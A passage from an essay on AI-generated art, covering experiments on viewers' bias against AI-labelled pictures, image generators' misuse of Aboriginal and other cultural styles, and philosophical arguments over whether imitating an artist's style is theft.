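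This was not an experiment, so it can't show whether people like a picture more because they think it is human-made, or assume that anything they love must have a human maker. A favourite picture is also not necessarily the most meaningful one. In Chen and colleagues' second dataset, which is more relevant to style, 230 people rated ten poems without knowing who wrote them. Five were by poets such as Shakespeare and Dickinson, and five were ChatGPT's imitations of other poets. The readers rated the imitations higher, and were more likely to think that a human had written the poems they rated highly.

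Researchers isolate the effect of belief by showing people the same pictures under different labels. In the label experiments that follow, every picture was AI-generated, but the researchers told participants that humans had made about half of them. Results are usually given as *d*, the difference between the average ratings divided by a measure of how much ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

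In *Where does the bias begin?*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran three such experiments with pictures that people in an earlier test could not reliably identify as AI-generated.

1. In the first, 65 people rated pairs of pictures from 1 to 7 for how much they liked them. Pictures averaged 5.29 with a human label and 4.87 with an AI label.
2. In the second, half of 126 students saw each picture for half a second while trying to remember a four-digit number. The others looked for at least five seconds and had instructions to think about its intended meaning. The human label was worth 0.11 points to the hurried group and 0.45 to the reflective one.
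3. In the third, with 127 people, the gap was 0.40 points when the pictures had only a label. It shrank to 0.12 when each also had a description of about 30 words suggesting what its forms might evoke.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the AI label does the most harm when viewers look for meaning, perhaps because they assume that nobody intended any. The second experiment is weak evidence for this, because the two groups differed in viewing time, mental load and instructions. The label may not have had time to affect the hurried group. The third experiment is more informative, because the descriptions, drafted with GPT-4, removed most of the gap without mentioning an artist or an intention. With some help, viewers could apparently find enough to think about in a picture they believed no person had made.

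*Will people embrace AI art?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects. Sixty students rated 80 paintings, and gave higher scores for liking, aesthetic value, creativity and delicacy to paintings labelled as human-made. An older experiment, *Humans versus AI* (Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues, 2023), asked 149 people to rate 30 paintings for liking, beauty, profundity and monetary worth.

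| Experiment | People | Liking (*d*) | Beauty or aesthetic value (*d*) | Other ratings (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, first experiment | 65 | 0.42 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Zhang and colleagues, first study | 60 | 0.73 | 0.92 | Creativity 0.63, delicacy 0.81 |
| Bellaiche and colleagues, first study | 149 | 0.17 | 0.22 | Profundity 0.47, worth 0.61 |

The three teams calculated *d* in different ways, so comparing figures within a row is safer than comparing them between rows. In Bellaiche's study, the AI label hardly affected how much people liked a painting but clearly reduced how profound they found it. The meta-analysis *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (de Rooij, 2025) found the same pattern, with a moderate effect on judgements about knowledge and meaning across 26 studies and a small one on emotion and liking across 27. Zhang's results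 don't fit this pattern, because the gap was smaller for creativity, which de Rooij groups with judgements about meaning, than for liking. On balance, knowing that a machine made a picture probably reduces its perceived depth more than its appeal.

The size of the effect depends a good deal on how the study is designed. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) reports that a rating-scale experiment with 250 people and a forced-choice experiment with 102 gave conflicting results, and that the preference for human art appears when people compare works directly. Wang's first experiment showed the pictures in pairs, which may have enlarged the gap. *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the bias is weaker among younger people. De Rooij told Dolan that many studies present AI as an independent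 artist, which may provoke a stronger reaction than its ordinary use as a tool.

### Does effort explain the gap?

People may rate AI pictures lower than human ones because they seem too easy to make. When quality is hard to judge, people often take effort as a sign of it, a habit that *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* describes as generally reliable but sometimes misleading. If this were the only reason, people should rate AI pictures as highly as human ones once they believe that the machine worked hard.

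Zhang and colleagues tested this with a fictional AI system called SuperPainter. They told 60 students that it had taken four years and 500 million yuan to develop and needed 30 to 40 minutes for each picture. The students ranked human artists first for effort, SuperPainter second and ordinary AI last. They rated pictures labelled as SuperPainter's as more creative, aesthetic and delicate than those labelled as ordinary AI's, but did not like them significantly more. Pictures labelled as human-made scored highest on all four ratings.

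Effort therefore seems to explain at most some of the gap. Even this is uncertain, because the description made SuperPainter sound better as well as slower, and the students may have expected higher quality from an expensive system. In Bellaiche's second study, with 148 people, how much effort people saw in a painting influenced the label's effect on liking and beauty, but not on profundity or worth. The two studies had different results for liking, and neither shows that effort accounts for the loss of depth.

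Other explanations concern the maker's mind. *Defending humankind* found in four experiments with 1,708 people that AI-labelled art seems less creative and therefore inspires less awe. In another of Zhang's studies, 85 people paid more attention to a painting's emotions when they thought a human had painted it. Dolese (2026), in *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, proposes that viewers value a work by reconstructing the human act behind it, including its intention, process and effort. That would explain why a slow machine gains so little, and it is close to what Leitch and Chen say about style. But Dolese presents no new data, and Wang's descriptions raised ratings of AI-labelled pictures without giving viewers any human act to reconstruct.

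All these experiments test whether an AI label changes how people see the labelled picture. Hoel fears that imitations change how people see the originals, which none of the experiments measured. The experiments' results do fit how people treated the Ghibli pictures. Everyone who made one knew that it came from ChatGPT, and this did little to spoil the fun, as one would expect if the label has only a small effect on liking. The owner of Mali the cat still wanted to hang his picture on the wall, though it probably mattered to him more because of the cat than because of the drawing.

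## What happens when the style belongs to a community?

The man who made a Ghibli-style picture of his cat borrowed from a studio that sells its films to the public, but some communities restrict who may use their designs. In many Aboriginal Australian traditions, a design tells the story of a particular place, and only people with the right connection to that place may paint it.

### Designs that only some people may paint

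Aboriginal people use the word Country for the land and waters a people belongs to, together with its kin and stories. Janke (2026) explains in *Writing and Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property in an AI World* that a writer cannot mix a story from one Country with another people's Country. Body painting is also restricted. According to Okely in *The problem with AI generated images*, each language group has its own markings, which hold sacred knowledge, and strict guidelines govern the design and how people apply it.

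A 1998 Australian court case shows how a community's rules can bind even a well-known artist. John Bulun Bulun, of the Ganalbingu people in Arnhem Land, had painted the magpie geese and water lilies of a waterhole sacred to his clan, and a textile company imported fabric that copied the painting. Ganalbingu law allowed him to paint the waterhole but required him to consult others about some uses of the picture. The judge decided that the clan did not own the copyright, but that Bulun Bulun had a duty not to use it against the clan's interests.

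The dotted paintings that many outsiders think of as Aboriginal art come mainly from the Central Desert. In the early 1970s, men at the settlement of Papunya began painting ceremonial designs on boards, some of which went on sale. Some early pictures showed secret details, which upset people in neighbouring communities, and the painters became more careful. Art historians generally think they used dense dots partly to cover what outsiders should not see. An image generator that learns to paint dots therefore learns what the painters chose to make public, but not how they decided what to hide.

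### A fake Wandjina

In August 2025, several Facebook history pages shared a picture of four people standing below a sandstone cliff painted with a thin figure about six metres tall. According to the caption, Indigenous Australians had painted the figure thousands of years ago in the Wandjina tradition of the Kimberley region. Wandjina, a creation spirit associated with rain, is sacred to three peoples of the region. A local artist and several archaeologists interviewed for *AI-generated Aboriginal art fakes 'disrespectful and upsetting'* (Dirga, 2025) had no doubt that the picture was fake. One of the people in it had an impossibly long arm, a common fault in AI-generated images.

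| | Wandjina paintings | The Facebook picture |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Usually inside a rock shelter | An open cliff face |
| Size and position | Up to 4 metres, usually horizontal | About 6 metres, upright |
| Head | Large, with rays or a halo that stands for clouds | No halo |
| Body | Large, with short arms and legs | Tall and thin, with six fingers on one hand |

The picture had little in common with the Wandjina tradition except the name. Kirsty Burgu, a Ngarinyin Worrorra artist living in the Kimberley, said that nothing about the design represented her people's paintings, and that it was disrespectful and upsetting to see a sacred being misused. The archaeologist Sven Ouzman explained that a Wandjina's custodians regard it as an ancestral being on or in the rock, not as an image, and that misrepresenting it "does violence to the being and this relationship".

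Fact-checkers at the news agencies AAP and Agence France-Presse examined the picture. By then, other accounts were also sharing it, sometimes mirrored, and presenting it as an ancient discovery in India.

One complaint is that the picture misrepresents the tradition, and a better generator could fix that by drawing the halo and the right number of fingers. A separate complaint is that someone without the authority to paint a Wandjina made one. A more accurate picture would make that problem worse because it would look more like the real thing.

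An image generator can misrepresent a community's art even when it tries to be respectful. ABC News' *Calls to protect Indigenous intellectual property from AI 'cultural theft'* (2025) describes what happened when journalists asked ChatGPT for an Aboriginal artwork about Ngunnawal country, which includes Canberra. The chatbot replied that it would stay in a "safe zone" of "respectful, generic dot-painting symbolism" and produced a dot painting of two goannas, a kind of lizard. The Ngunnawal elder Jude Barlow said that none of her people's art is dot painting. When the journalists asked for an accompanying story, ChatGPT named the goannas Buru and Yarra, which Barlow translated as "kangaroo" and "goodbye". The Ngunnawal had painstakingly reconstructed their language after government policies of removing Aboriginal children from their families had badly damaged it.

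### Selling "Aboriginal" pictures

Guenzler (2025), in *Adobe slammed for use of AI-Generated images of Indigenous people and artworks*, found AI-generated paintings and portraits for sale on Adobe Stock, which licenses pictures for commercial use. The portraits, labelled as Indigenous Australians, showed people with random markings that belonged to no clan, and one man wore a Native American-style headband. Kylie Hill, a Wanyi and Kalkadoon artist, objected that "people should be paying the real artists, not Adobe fakes". Hannah McGlade, a Noongar woman who advises the United Nations on human rights, suggested a boycott if Adobe did not act.

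Adobe replied that its stock pictures reflect "the creative vision of its contributors" and are not factual unless marked as editorial. It did not answer most of the questions about consent. Five months later, ABC News still found hundreds of AI-generated Aboriginal-style pictures on the site.

Customers were using such pictures too. Crikey, an Australian news site, found an AI-generated dot painting from Adobe Stock on a University of Western Australia web page about a referendum on Indigenous representation. It found another on a childcare diary seller's website, which also carried a statement supporting Indigenous cultural practices. Neither customer probably meant any disrespect. A stock site does not tell customers whose permission a design would need, and an AI-generated picture has no painter to ask.

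Sellers were imitating Aboriginal art long before they had AI. In 2022, Australia's Productivity Commission, a government research body, counted Indigenous-style products by non-Indigenous people as inauthentic, along with unauthorised uses of Indigenous cultural property. Crikey reports that non-Indigenous people had made 80% of the Indigenous-style images on one stock site the commission analysed. A generator trained on such a collection would learn "Aboriginal art" mostly from imitators, even if licensing the images from their uploaders solved the copyright problem.

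### Do generators favour a Western, commercial look?

Researchers studying other cultures have found a similar loss of local detail. In *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models* (2023), Basu, Babu and Pruthi asked 540 people in 27 countries how well pictures of common things, such as a house, reflected their surroundings. When the prompt named no country, the pictures looked most like the United States, followed by India. Average scores for most other countries were below 3 out of 5. Adding a country's name raised the score by 1.44 points for DALL-E 2, an early OpenAI generator, and by 0.75 for Stable Diffusion.

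Naming a country in a prompt can also produce stereotyped images. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues held five focus groups with people from different Indian subcultures for a 2024 study of generated pictures of India. They identified a problem they called exoticism, in which generators exaggerate a culture's most recognisable features and lose accurate detail. Both studies used generators that are now old, and neither was mainly about artistic style.

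In the more recent tests by Xing and colleagues, three Chinese generators stereotyped the Chinese painter Qi Baishi less than OpenAI's and Google's did. They also stereotyped Van Gogh less, so the difference may have nothing to do with culture, and part of the problem may be a general tendency to produce what is obvious.

Meyer explains this preference with the idea of "platform realism", a term borrowed from the writer Jacob Birken. On this account, commercial generators produce pictures that match a label at a glance and that users will probably like. The pictures are not meant to show the world as it is, and they tend to resemble ones users have already seen. A prompt for a sunny park gives a generic park that "existed nowhere and never".

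The Western bias enters partly through ratings. Developers filtered training pictures for Stable Diffusion with a program that predicts how attractive people will find a picture. That program was trained on ratings from a fairly small group of users, mostly men from the United States and Europe. Many of its highest-scoring pictures were watercolours of exotic streets and portraits of conventionally attractive young white women. Companies then adjust their generators according to which results customers enlarge, share or like, so the tastes of existing customers shape what later ones see.

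Meyer's example is Midjourney. In March 2023, version 5 produced more ethnically diverse people by default, but when Meyer entered the prompt "family" in a later version, the people were white again. Meyer thinks customers disliked the change. This is a reasonable guess, but a few pictures from one prompt can't show why the company changed its model.

Other companies have tried to counter the Western default. OpenAI had ChatGPT add details about diversity to users' prompts, and in 2024 Google paused its generator's ability to make pictures of people after a similar method produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. These cases show that a Western default is not inevitable, though adding words to a prompt won't make up for training data that contains little of a tradition.

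The ABC's pictures fit Meyer's account well, since the style's label had come to stand for a kind of decoration. The journalists had ChatGPT write a Midjourney prompt for a Central Australian dot painting with "authentic Indigenous art style" and "museum-quality". The Wiradyuri artist Birrunga agreed that the results looked like Central Desert works, but said they lacked the story and would suit someone with matching curtains.

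### When is cultural appropriation wrong?

Philosophers disagree about whether borrowing from another culture is wrong in itself. James O. Young defends most of it in *Cultural Appropriation and the Arts* (2008). He distinguishes taking objects, such as a carving, from taking content, such as styles, motifs and stories, and argues that cultures do not own styles in general. He thinks borrowing a style is wrong only when it harms members of the culture, for instance by spreading falsehoods about them or taking away their livelihood, or when it causes "profound offence", which strikes at people's deepest values or sense of who they are. Even profoundly offensive borrowing can be permissible, in his view, if the work has enough value and the artist doesn't offend people needlessly.

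On this view, someone who generates a dotted pattern for their own phone case probably does nothing wrong. The Facebook Wandjina is much harder to defend, because it was false, distressed people and had no obvious artistic purpose. Young's argument also depends heavily on the value of artistic expression, which is a good reason to protect a painter who explores a borrowed style for years, but a weaker reason to protect a company that supplies any style on request.

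Erich Hatala Matthes puts more weight on power, arguing in papers from 2016 and 2019 that appropriation is wrong when it expresses or worsens oppression, for example by making outsiders seem more credible about a culture than its own members. This explains why a fake Aboriginal painting seems worse than a fake Delft tile. It also fits what Barlow told ABC News, that false AI stories can interfere with Aboriginal people's efforts to tell their own. The artists are also in a weak economic position. The Productivity Commission found that those who sold through art centres had an average income of just over A$3,200 in 2019–20.

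One generated picture does very little to worsen oppression, so Matthes's account applies better to the companies that make and sell such pictures in bulk than to individual users. The account explains Burgu's objection less well, because she would presumably still object to the misuse of a sacred being if her people were rich and powerful.

In *Cultural Appropriation and the Intimacy of Groups* (2019), C. Thi Nguyen and Matthew Strohl argue that some practices help to hold a group together, much as private jokes and nicknames do for a couple. If a friend started using a couple's nicknames for each other, the couple could reasonably ask the friend to stop without having to prove any harm. Nguyen and Strohl think that groups have a similar say over their intimate practices, and that outsiders should normally respect their requests.

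This account fits the Wandjina case best. It also gives a company a reason to act as soon as a community asks, before anyone has measured the damage. It works less well for designs that artists make for the general public, though buying a painting doesn't give someone permission to produce more. Because the account depends on what a group wants, a company would have to find that out, and it can't do so from captions or a web scrape.

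### Is this a new form of colonialism?

In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue that businesses now take data from human life much as colonial powers took land and resources, a practice they call data colonialism. The methods differ, and Couldry and Mejias do not claim that collecting data is as violent as conquest, but they see in both the habit of treating something as free for the taking and then turning it into private wealth. They compare online terms of service with the *Requerimiento*, a demand for submission that Spanish conquerors read out in Spanish to people who did not understand it.

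An essay in the Green European Journal applies this to image generators, arguing that companies take culture from the open web and sell the results by subscription. Stasiuk and McMullan make a similar charge about the Adobe pictures in *How AI is creating a new form of tech colonialism*. Birrunga called the use of his people as a resource "colonisation 101".

The comparison describes the lack of consent well, especially in Australia, where British settlers treated the land as if nobody owned it. But training on a picture leaves the original where it was, whereas people who lose their land can no longer live on it. Couldry and Mejias also apply the idea to nearly everyone who uses the internet, so it doesn't explain why a Ngunnawal elder has a different complaint from a person whose holiday photographs are in the same training data. That difference depends on who may use a design and what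 has already happened to the people it belongs to.

### Who can speak for a tradition?

Critics of appropriation claims often point out that cultures have no clear owners. Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that treating culture as property misdescribes how people make and share it. Some traditions do lack clear boundaries. Many coastal Indigenous peoples in Canada and the United States use formline, a way of drawing in which a continuous line connects the parts of a design. Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Nuu-chah-nulth artists speak out against AI-generated art and fashion models* (2026) quotes a young artist, Koyah Morgan-Banke, who calls the AI version "formline vomit". She can speak for her own training and work, but no single nation could license formline for all the peoples who use it.

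The objection is weaker for particular designs. The three peoples who share the Wandjina know who they are, and the Ganalbingu could tell a court who had rights in a waterhole. A company also doesn't have permission just because it is unclear who can give it. If nobody can consent on behalf of "Aboriginal art" as a whole, a company that wants to use it properly will have to seek permission for smaller bodies of work.

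Appropriation also has benefits that a strict rule against it would lose. Albert Namatjira, an Arrernte man, became one of Australia's most famous painters by using European watercolour methods to paint his own Country, and the Papunya painters adopted acrylics. Few people would want to undo these exchanges, or Van Gogh's borrowing from Japanese prints, and most of the Indigenous critics quoted here are not asking for that. Janke's True Tracks framework has ten principles for using Indigenous material, including consultation, attribution and a share of the benefits. An outsider could work with a community under these principles, but they would be awkward to follow for someone who wants to generate an image in seconds.

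Leaving a tradition out of the training data can erase it in another way. A generator trained without Aboriginal art would fill its pictures of Australian galleries with other people's work. It might also produce worse dot paintings, based on whatever imitations remained in the data. Developers could reduce the problem by training on works that communities have agreed to share and leaving out restricted ones. Several Indigenous groups already have rules for such decisions. Canada's OCAP principles, for example, assert First Nations' ownership, control, access and possession of their data. Janke likewise calls for more Indigenous AI technicians and a real role for Indigenous people in government decisions about AI, which goes beyond asking to be left out.

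### What protection exists in late 2026?

Most existing laws deal with misrepresentation. In the United States, the Indian Arts and Crafts Act of 1990 bans sellers from falsely suggesting that Native Americans made a product. In 2019, an Australian court fined a souvenir company A$2.3 million for implying that Aboriginal people had made goods that came from Indonesia. A seller who labels a picture as AI-generated can avoid both kinds of liability. According to Crikey, Etsy's policy has a similar gap because it bans false claims of Indigenous origin only for North America and allows "Indigenous-style" goods made by non-Indigenous people.

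Copyright protects particular works for a limited time, so designs that are thousands of years old fall outside it. A few countries offer more protection. Panama, for example, passed a law in 2000 that lets Indigenous peoples register collective rights in traditional designs, such as the Guna people's *mola* textiles. But a national register has little effect on a generator run from another country.

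An international agreement could help with that. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, set up a committee in 2000 to work on traditional knowledge and on traditional cultural expressions, which include designs, songs and dances. The committee's work led to a treaty in 2024, but that treaty doesn't cover art. It mainly requires patent applicants to disclose the genetic resources and associated knowledge they used. WIPO instructed the committee to try to finish an agreement on the rest in 2026 and 2027, without deciding its form in advance. The Council of the EU (2025) wants any such agreement to be non-binding.

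The committee met in March 2026 and, as WIPO's *IGC 52 Summary* (2026) records, decided to continue with the same drafts at its next session. Namboodiri (2026), in *Talks on protection of traditional knowledge and traditional cultural expressions stalled*, blames wealthy countries for the delay. This report comes from the Third World Network, an advocacy group, but its account of the disputes is specific:

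- Delegates could not agree to remove the brackets around "Peoples" in "Indigenous Peoples". Brackets mark text that is still in dispute, and the word matters because peoples have a right to self-determination in international law.
- They disagreed about whether protection should be retroactive. A rule that covered only future uses might leave alone every model that companies have already trained.
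- African countries complained that three days of information sessions had delayed the negotiations, while Germany, speaking for a group of developed countries, called the sessions very helpful.

The fund that helps Indigenous representatives attend had nearly run out and paid for only two of them. The committee met again from 16 to 25 September, according to WIPO's *Brief summary of documents* (2026). At a side event, WHO (2026) and others discussed how AI affects consent and attribution in traditional medicine, not art.

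The Australian government has promised a law on Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property, the term there for a people's rights over its knowledge, stories and designs. EconoTimes' *Australian Artist Warns AI Could Undermine First Nations Artists' Control* (2026) reports that Australian law still did not recognise this as a legal right at the start of November 2026. A law that only required honest labels would have dealt with the false caption on the Facebook Wandjina. To meet Burgu's other objection, the promised law would have to give the Wandjina's custodians a say in whether anyone makes such a picture.

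## Is taking a style a wrong done to the artist?

The custodians of the Wandjina can point to rules about who may paint it, but an illustrator has no such rules, since artists have always learned from one another's work without asking. If generating pictures in her style wrongs her, it must be for another reason, and artists have offered two. One is that the people who built the generator took her labour. The other is that her style is part of who she is, so a stranger who uses it speaks as her without permission. Karla Ortiz made both complaints when she told The New York Times that image generators have data that doesn't belong to them, and said of that data, "It feels like my identity." The two arguments rest on different premises and have different weaknesses.

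### The labour argument

The philosopher Trystan Goetze, who quotes Ortiz's remark, gives a detailed defence of the labour complaint in *AI Art is Theft* (2024). Goetze starts by asking what protesting artists mean by "theft". An open letter called the training of generators "the greatest art heist in history", but a heist removes something from its place, and the artists still have their pictures. Plagiarism, or taking credit for someone else's creation, describes some uses of generators but not most of them. Goetze takes the copying of a living artist's style more seriously, because it can cost the artist commissions. But a defender could say that users who imitate a style are beginners, like art students, and will move on to more original work. Goetze therefore concentrates on the theft of labour. The argument runs roughly as follows:

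1. People own their labour, including the labour of their minds.
2. An artist who makes a picture from things anyone may use, such as ideas, techniques and works in the public domain, puts her labour into it and so comes to own it.
3. Using what someone owns without her consent is a kind of theft, unless an accepted custom already permits that use.
4. Developers used billions of pictures to build image generators without asking the artists, and no accepted custom permitted this.
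5. Therefore, the developers stole from the artists.

The first two steps come from John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, who held that people acquire property by mixing their labour with unclaimed natural resources. Goetze also draws on a digital artist's comparison with farming, in which robots harvest a farmer's wheat without permission and deliver it to bakers. The bakers do real work, but they have no right to the wheat.

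This argument is about pictures rather than styles, so it applies to everyone whose work the developers scraped, including people whose names have no effect in a prompt. An illustrator with ten pictures in the training data, far too few for the generator to imitate her, has the same kind of complaint as Greg Rutkowski. If the argument works, the developers were wrong to build the generator the way they did, even if nobody ever uses it to imitate a living artist.

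An artist has a much stronger claim to have been wronged when someone fine-tunes a model on their work than when that work is a tiny part of a general training set. In a collection of 5 billion pictures, 300 by the same illustrator are about one in 17 million. When a stranger fine-tuned a model on Hollie Mengert's work, every picture he added was hers, and he chose them for her style.

### Is it theft if nothing is missing?

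An artist whose style is imitated still has every picture, unlike a farmer whose wheat is taken. Record companies had a similar problem with file sharing. *Changing the Conversation on Art + AI* (Bonner, 2026) recounts that the companies mostly pursued their cases as infringement instead of theft, because copying a song doesn't deprive anyone of it.

Goetze replies that theft doesn't require a loss. On this account, theft is wrong because the thief uses something that belongs to another person without her consent, which treats her as a mere means to someone else's ends. Goetze borrows an example from Kai Spiekermann and colleagues, who point out that secretly copying someone's notes is wrong even if the copier does something useful with them.

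The example shows that one can wrong people without depriving them of anything. But notes are usually private, whereas the artists had published their pictures. Anyone may look at a published picture, describe it, criticise it or learn from it without asking. Owning a picture therefore can't give someone a say over every use of it, and Locke's theory doesn't determine which uses need permission. The argument depends mostly on the claim in step 4 that no accepted custom permitted training.

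Goetze compares the artists to people who post personal news on Facebook to keep in touch with friends, and who may reasonably object when the company uses it to target advertising. Artists likewise put pictures online for people to enjoy and learn from, and until recently most had no idea that anyone was collecting them to train AI. This is a good answer to the objection that the pictures were public, because someone who makes a thing public for one purpose has not agreed to its use for every other purpose.

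Artists who post their work today know about AI training, but many can't easily stop posting. *Glaze* (2023), which presents a tool that helps artists resist imitation, surveyed 1,207 people, nearly all of them professional artists. In one subgroup of those reacting to AI imitation, 55% thought reducing their online presence would significantly affect their careers. Some people have made their refusal explicit anyway. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists who resist generative AI, describes "data strikes", in which people delete or withhold their work. Fan-fiction writers, for instance, have taken down publicly available stories.

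Still, a practice isn't wrong just because no custom permits it. When search engines began copying pictures to index them, no custom permitted that either. Most artists came to accept it, presumably because it brought people to their websites. Goetze notes that the models behind image generators were used earlier to write descriptions of pictures automatically. If the lack of consent were the whole problem, training a model to describe pictures for blind people would be just as wrong as training one to replace illustrators.

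Goetze accepts something close to this, concluding that many other kinds of AI may also rely on theft. It seems more plausible that consent matters most when the new use works against the person who made the original work. This narrows the argument but still covers the case artists care about most.

"Exploitation" may be a better word than "theft", though it isn't a perfect fit. It usually means taking unfair advantage of someone, and Karl Marx applied it to employers who pay workers less than the value of their labour. But as Goetze points out, artists own their tools and never sold their labour to AI developers. The developers are more like free riders, who benefit from a shared effort without contributing to it. They paid for engineers, processors and electricity, but mostly not for the pictures they needed to make their product. One can call this unfair without claiming that the artists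 lost anything.

### Human artists copy too

All artists learn partly from other people's pictures. The digital-rights group EFF says that a generator is shown many images until it can respond properly to a prompt, and that "this is just how people do it, too". The animator Nina Paley goes further in *Soul and Intention*, saying that humans are imitators whose genius lies in a shared culture, and that people who hate AI believe in a myth of originality. If learning from someone's pictures without permission is theft, so is almost all art, and if it isn't, it is hard to see why training a generator would be.

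Some critics argue that machines don't really learn or create. Goetze sets this argument aside and looks for moral differences instead. This is wise, because even if generators learned exactly as people do, the companies would still have made a product from artists' work without asking them.

*AI Art and its Impact on Artists* (Jiang, Brown and colleagues, 2023) objects to saying that a generator is "inspired" by pictures, because the word draws attention away from the organisations that built the generator. The useful comparison is therefore between an art student and a company, rather than a student and a piece of software. The student and the company differ in scale, speed, consent and what they give back.

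Scale and speed matter only because of their effects. Someone who could study a million pictures in a weekend would wrong nobody by doing so. Locke thought people could take things from the commons only if they left "enough, and as good" for others. Goetze adapts this condition to generators, which use up no pictures but produce new ones so fast that they crowd out the competition. That harm is serious, but a studio would do the same harm to an illustrator by hiring a thousand people to draw like her.

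Consent matters more, partly because artists' own customs are less permissive than the objection suggests. Goetze quotes the writer Austin Kleon, who advises artists to copy their heroes but to "steal the thinking behind the style" and not just the style. Students copy to learn how to work without copying. Illustrators would probably think less of a colleague who spent her whole career imitating another living illustrator's work. Human copying is therefore a better defence of training than of a service that supplies new pictures in a named living artist's style.

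Mutual benefit seems to be the most important difference because it helps explain why artists let each other copy. A student who borrows from older artists may later teach, make work that others can borrow from, or send admirers to the artists she learned from. AI companies also give something back, since artists can use free models such as Stable Diffusion. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) points out that an artist may embrace AI tools while rejecting the economic models of the companies behind them. But a free tool is poor compensation for an illustrator whose clients use it instead of hiring her. It is consistent for her to let students learn from her pictures but refuse a company that wants to compete with her.

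### Who gains and who loses?

Goetze also argues that image generators distribute benefits unfairly. The philosopher John Rawls held that inequalities in goods such as income, opportunity and the social bases of self-respect are unjust unless they benefit the worst off. Generators mostly benefit large technology companies, while some of the first people to suffer are low-paid artists in East Asia, who do much of the world's animation and game production.

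The argument is weaker than it looks because Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a whole society. The worst-off people in a society are not necessarily the worst-off in its creative industries, and some of society's worst-off may gain from cheap pictures.

The argument from ownership may also fail to protect the poorest artists. Animators on work-for-hire contracts don't own their drawings. If the studio sold the drawings as training data, the developer would have the owner's consent, but the animators might get nothing. Pol Clarissou, a critic on the left, calls online artists' reaction "reactionary" for treating creative work as private property, but agrees that there are legitimate grounds to criticise how the technology fits into systems of exploitation. People who worry mainly about the poorest artists have reason to care more about pay and bargaining power than about who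 owns the pictures.

Defenders of image generators say the tools let far more people make pictures. The philosopher Matthew Silk (2025) considers a future in which fewer people make a living as artists but more people make art for themselves, and asks why we should assume art would be worse off. *Art and the science of generative AI* (2023) similarly describes generative AI as a new medium, not the end of art. Access to image generators is more than a convenience for some people whom conventional drawing programs may serve badly, such as those studied in *Exploring Use and Perceptions of Generative AI Art Tools by Blind Artists* (2024).

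*Generative AI and Creative Work* (2025) criticises the claim that AI "democratises" creativity. It argues that the claim separates an idea from the work of carrying it out, and treats bypassing the usual skills as opening creativity to everyone. The criticism fits what illustrators say about discovering their style while drawing. But it is no reason to deny a picture to someone who can't draw and only wants one for a birthday card.

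The access argument is a good reason to have image generators, but a much weaker reason to let them imitate living artists without permission. Ogbogu Kalu needed a consistent style for his comics, but he could have used the style of a willing illustrator, or of someone who died a century ago, instead of Mengert's. Public benefits matter in setting the rules, but they don't usually excuse using someone's work against her wishes when there are other ways to get the same benefit.

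Silk also warns against objections that would expand copyright too far. Such an expansion could hurt artists. According to *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, online platforms have for decades enforced copyright for powerful corporations, harming independent artists such as music remixers and fan-fiction writers. A right to stop every imitation of a style would probably help a large film studio more than a freelancer, and the studio might use it against freelancers whose drawings slightly resemble its films.

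### The identity argument

Richard Wollheim thought that an individual style was psychologically real, and he described the process behind it in three parts: concepts for thinking about artistic resources such as line and colour, rules for using those resources, and a disposition to follow the rules. In *Personal Style and Artistic Style*, Riggle (2015) gives the example of a painter who avoids outlines and bright colours and keeps the lighting even. A higher rule, that the canvas should be simple and clean, unifies the others.

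Wollheim said little about why a painter settles on some rules over others. The philosopher Jenefer Robinson explains the choice by the painter's character. In *Artistic style* (1998), an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she sets out the theory that a style is a way of doing something that expresses the artist's personality and ways of thinking and feeling. On this theory, subject matter is part of an artist's style only if the choice of subject expresses who they are, which would explain why it is part of some artists' styles and not others'.

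But artists can be quite unlike their work. Robinson's example is Tolstoy, who was quarrelsome and intolerant but wrote about the characters in *Anna Karenina* with great compassion. Robinson therefore linked style to the personality that a work seems to express, whatever the artist was like. Riggle thinks this abandons Wollheim's idea that a style is something real in the artist, and proposes instead that style expresses an artist's ideals for her art. A nervous person can aspire to paint serene pictures. Riggle imagines an art student who learns to paint anything in a thousand ways, none of which appeals to him as his own. The student has plenty of skill but no style, a description that would also fit an image generator.

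These theories suggest the following argument, though Wollheim, Robinson and Riggle do not make it themselves:

1. An artist's individual style expresses her character, or the ideals for her art that she has developed over years of work.
2. People who know the style therefore tend to take pictures in it as expressing her.
3. She has a claim to decide what others express as if they were her.
4. Someone who generates a picture in her style without her consent makes something that seems to express her, though she had no part in it.
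5. Therefore, this person wrongs her.

The theories themselves raise an objection, because if they are right, nobody can take an artist's style, only its look. On the account that Robinson describes, even a perfect forgery has no style, because it imitates a style and doesn't express the painter's self. Riggle says much the same of a poser, who may look exactly like someone with style. But the argument can survive this objection, since a forged letter harms its supposed writer when readers take it to be hers, even if the forger doesn't share her beliefs.

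A more serious objection is that nobody owns a style. *Artistic Style as the Expression of Ideals* (Hopkins and Riggle, 2021) says that a style is a particular artist's because of its history, usually because she created or developed it. Other people can still work in it, as forgers and workshop assistants do. Hopkins and Riggle also think that a style makes a mild claim on other artists, who should consider what they can learn from it but need not imitate it. On this view, someone who merely imitates a style misses its point but wrongs no one by doing so.

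The third premise therefore needs support from something other than the nature of style. The best support is probably a comparison with a person's voice. Nobody owns a way of speaking, and impressionists imitate famous voices freely, but an impressionist who uses your voice to telephone your bank wrongs you. Some places have a right of publicity that reflects a similar idea. Whether the imitation wrongs someone depends on how the imitator uses the voice and whether listeners can tell whose it is. An artist whose style closely resembles several other people's therefore has a weaker claim than one whose style viewers recognise immediately.

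The French philosopher Michel Foucault would have rejected the first premise. As Robinson explains, he thought that a unified style was one of the principles by which people identify an author, and so a social construction that does not exist independently in the artist. Even if he was right, the construction affects real artists, because people who think they recognise an artist's style will hold her responsible for the picture's message.

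### Three kinds of harm

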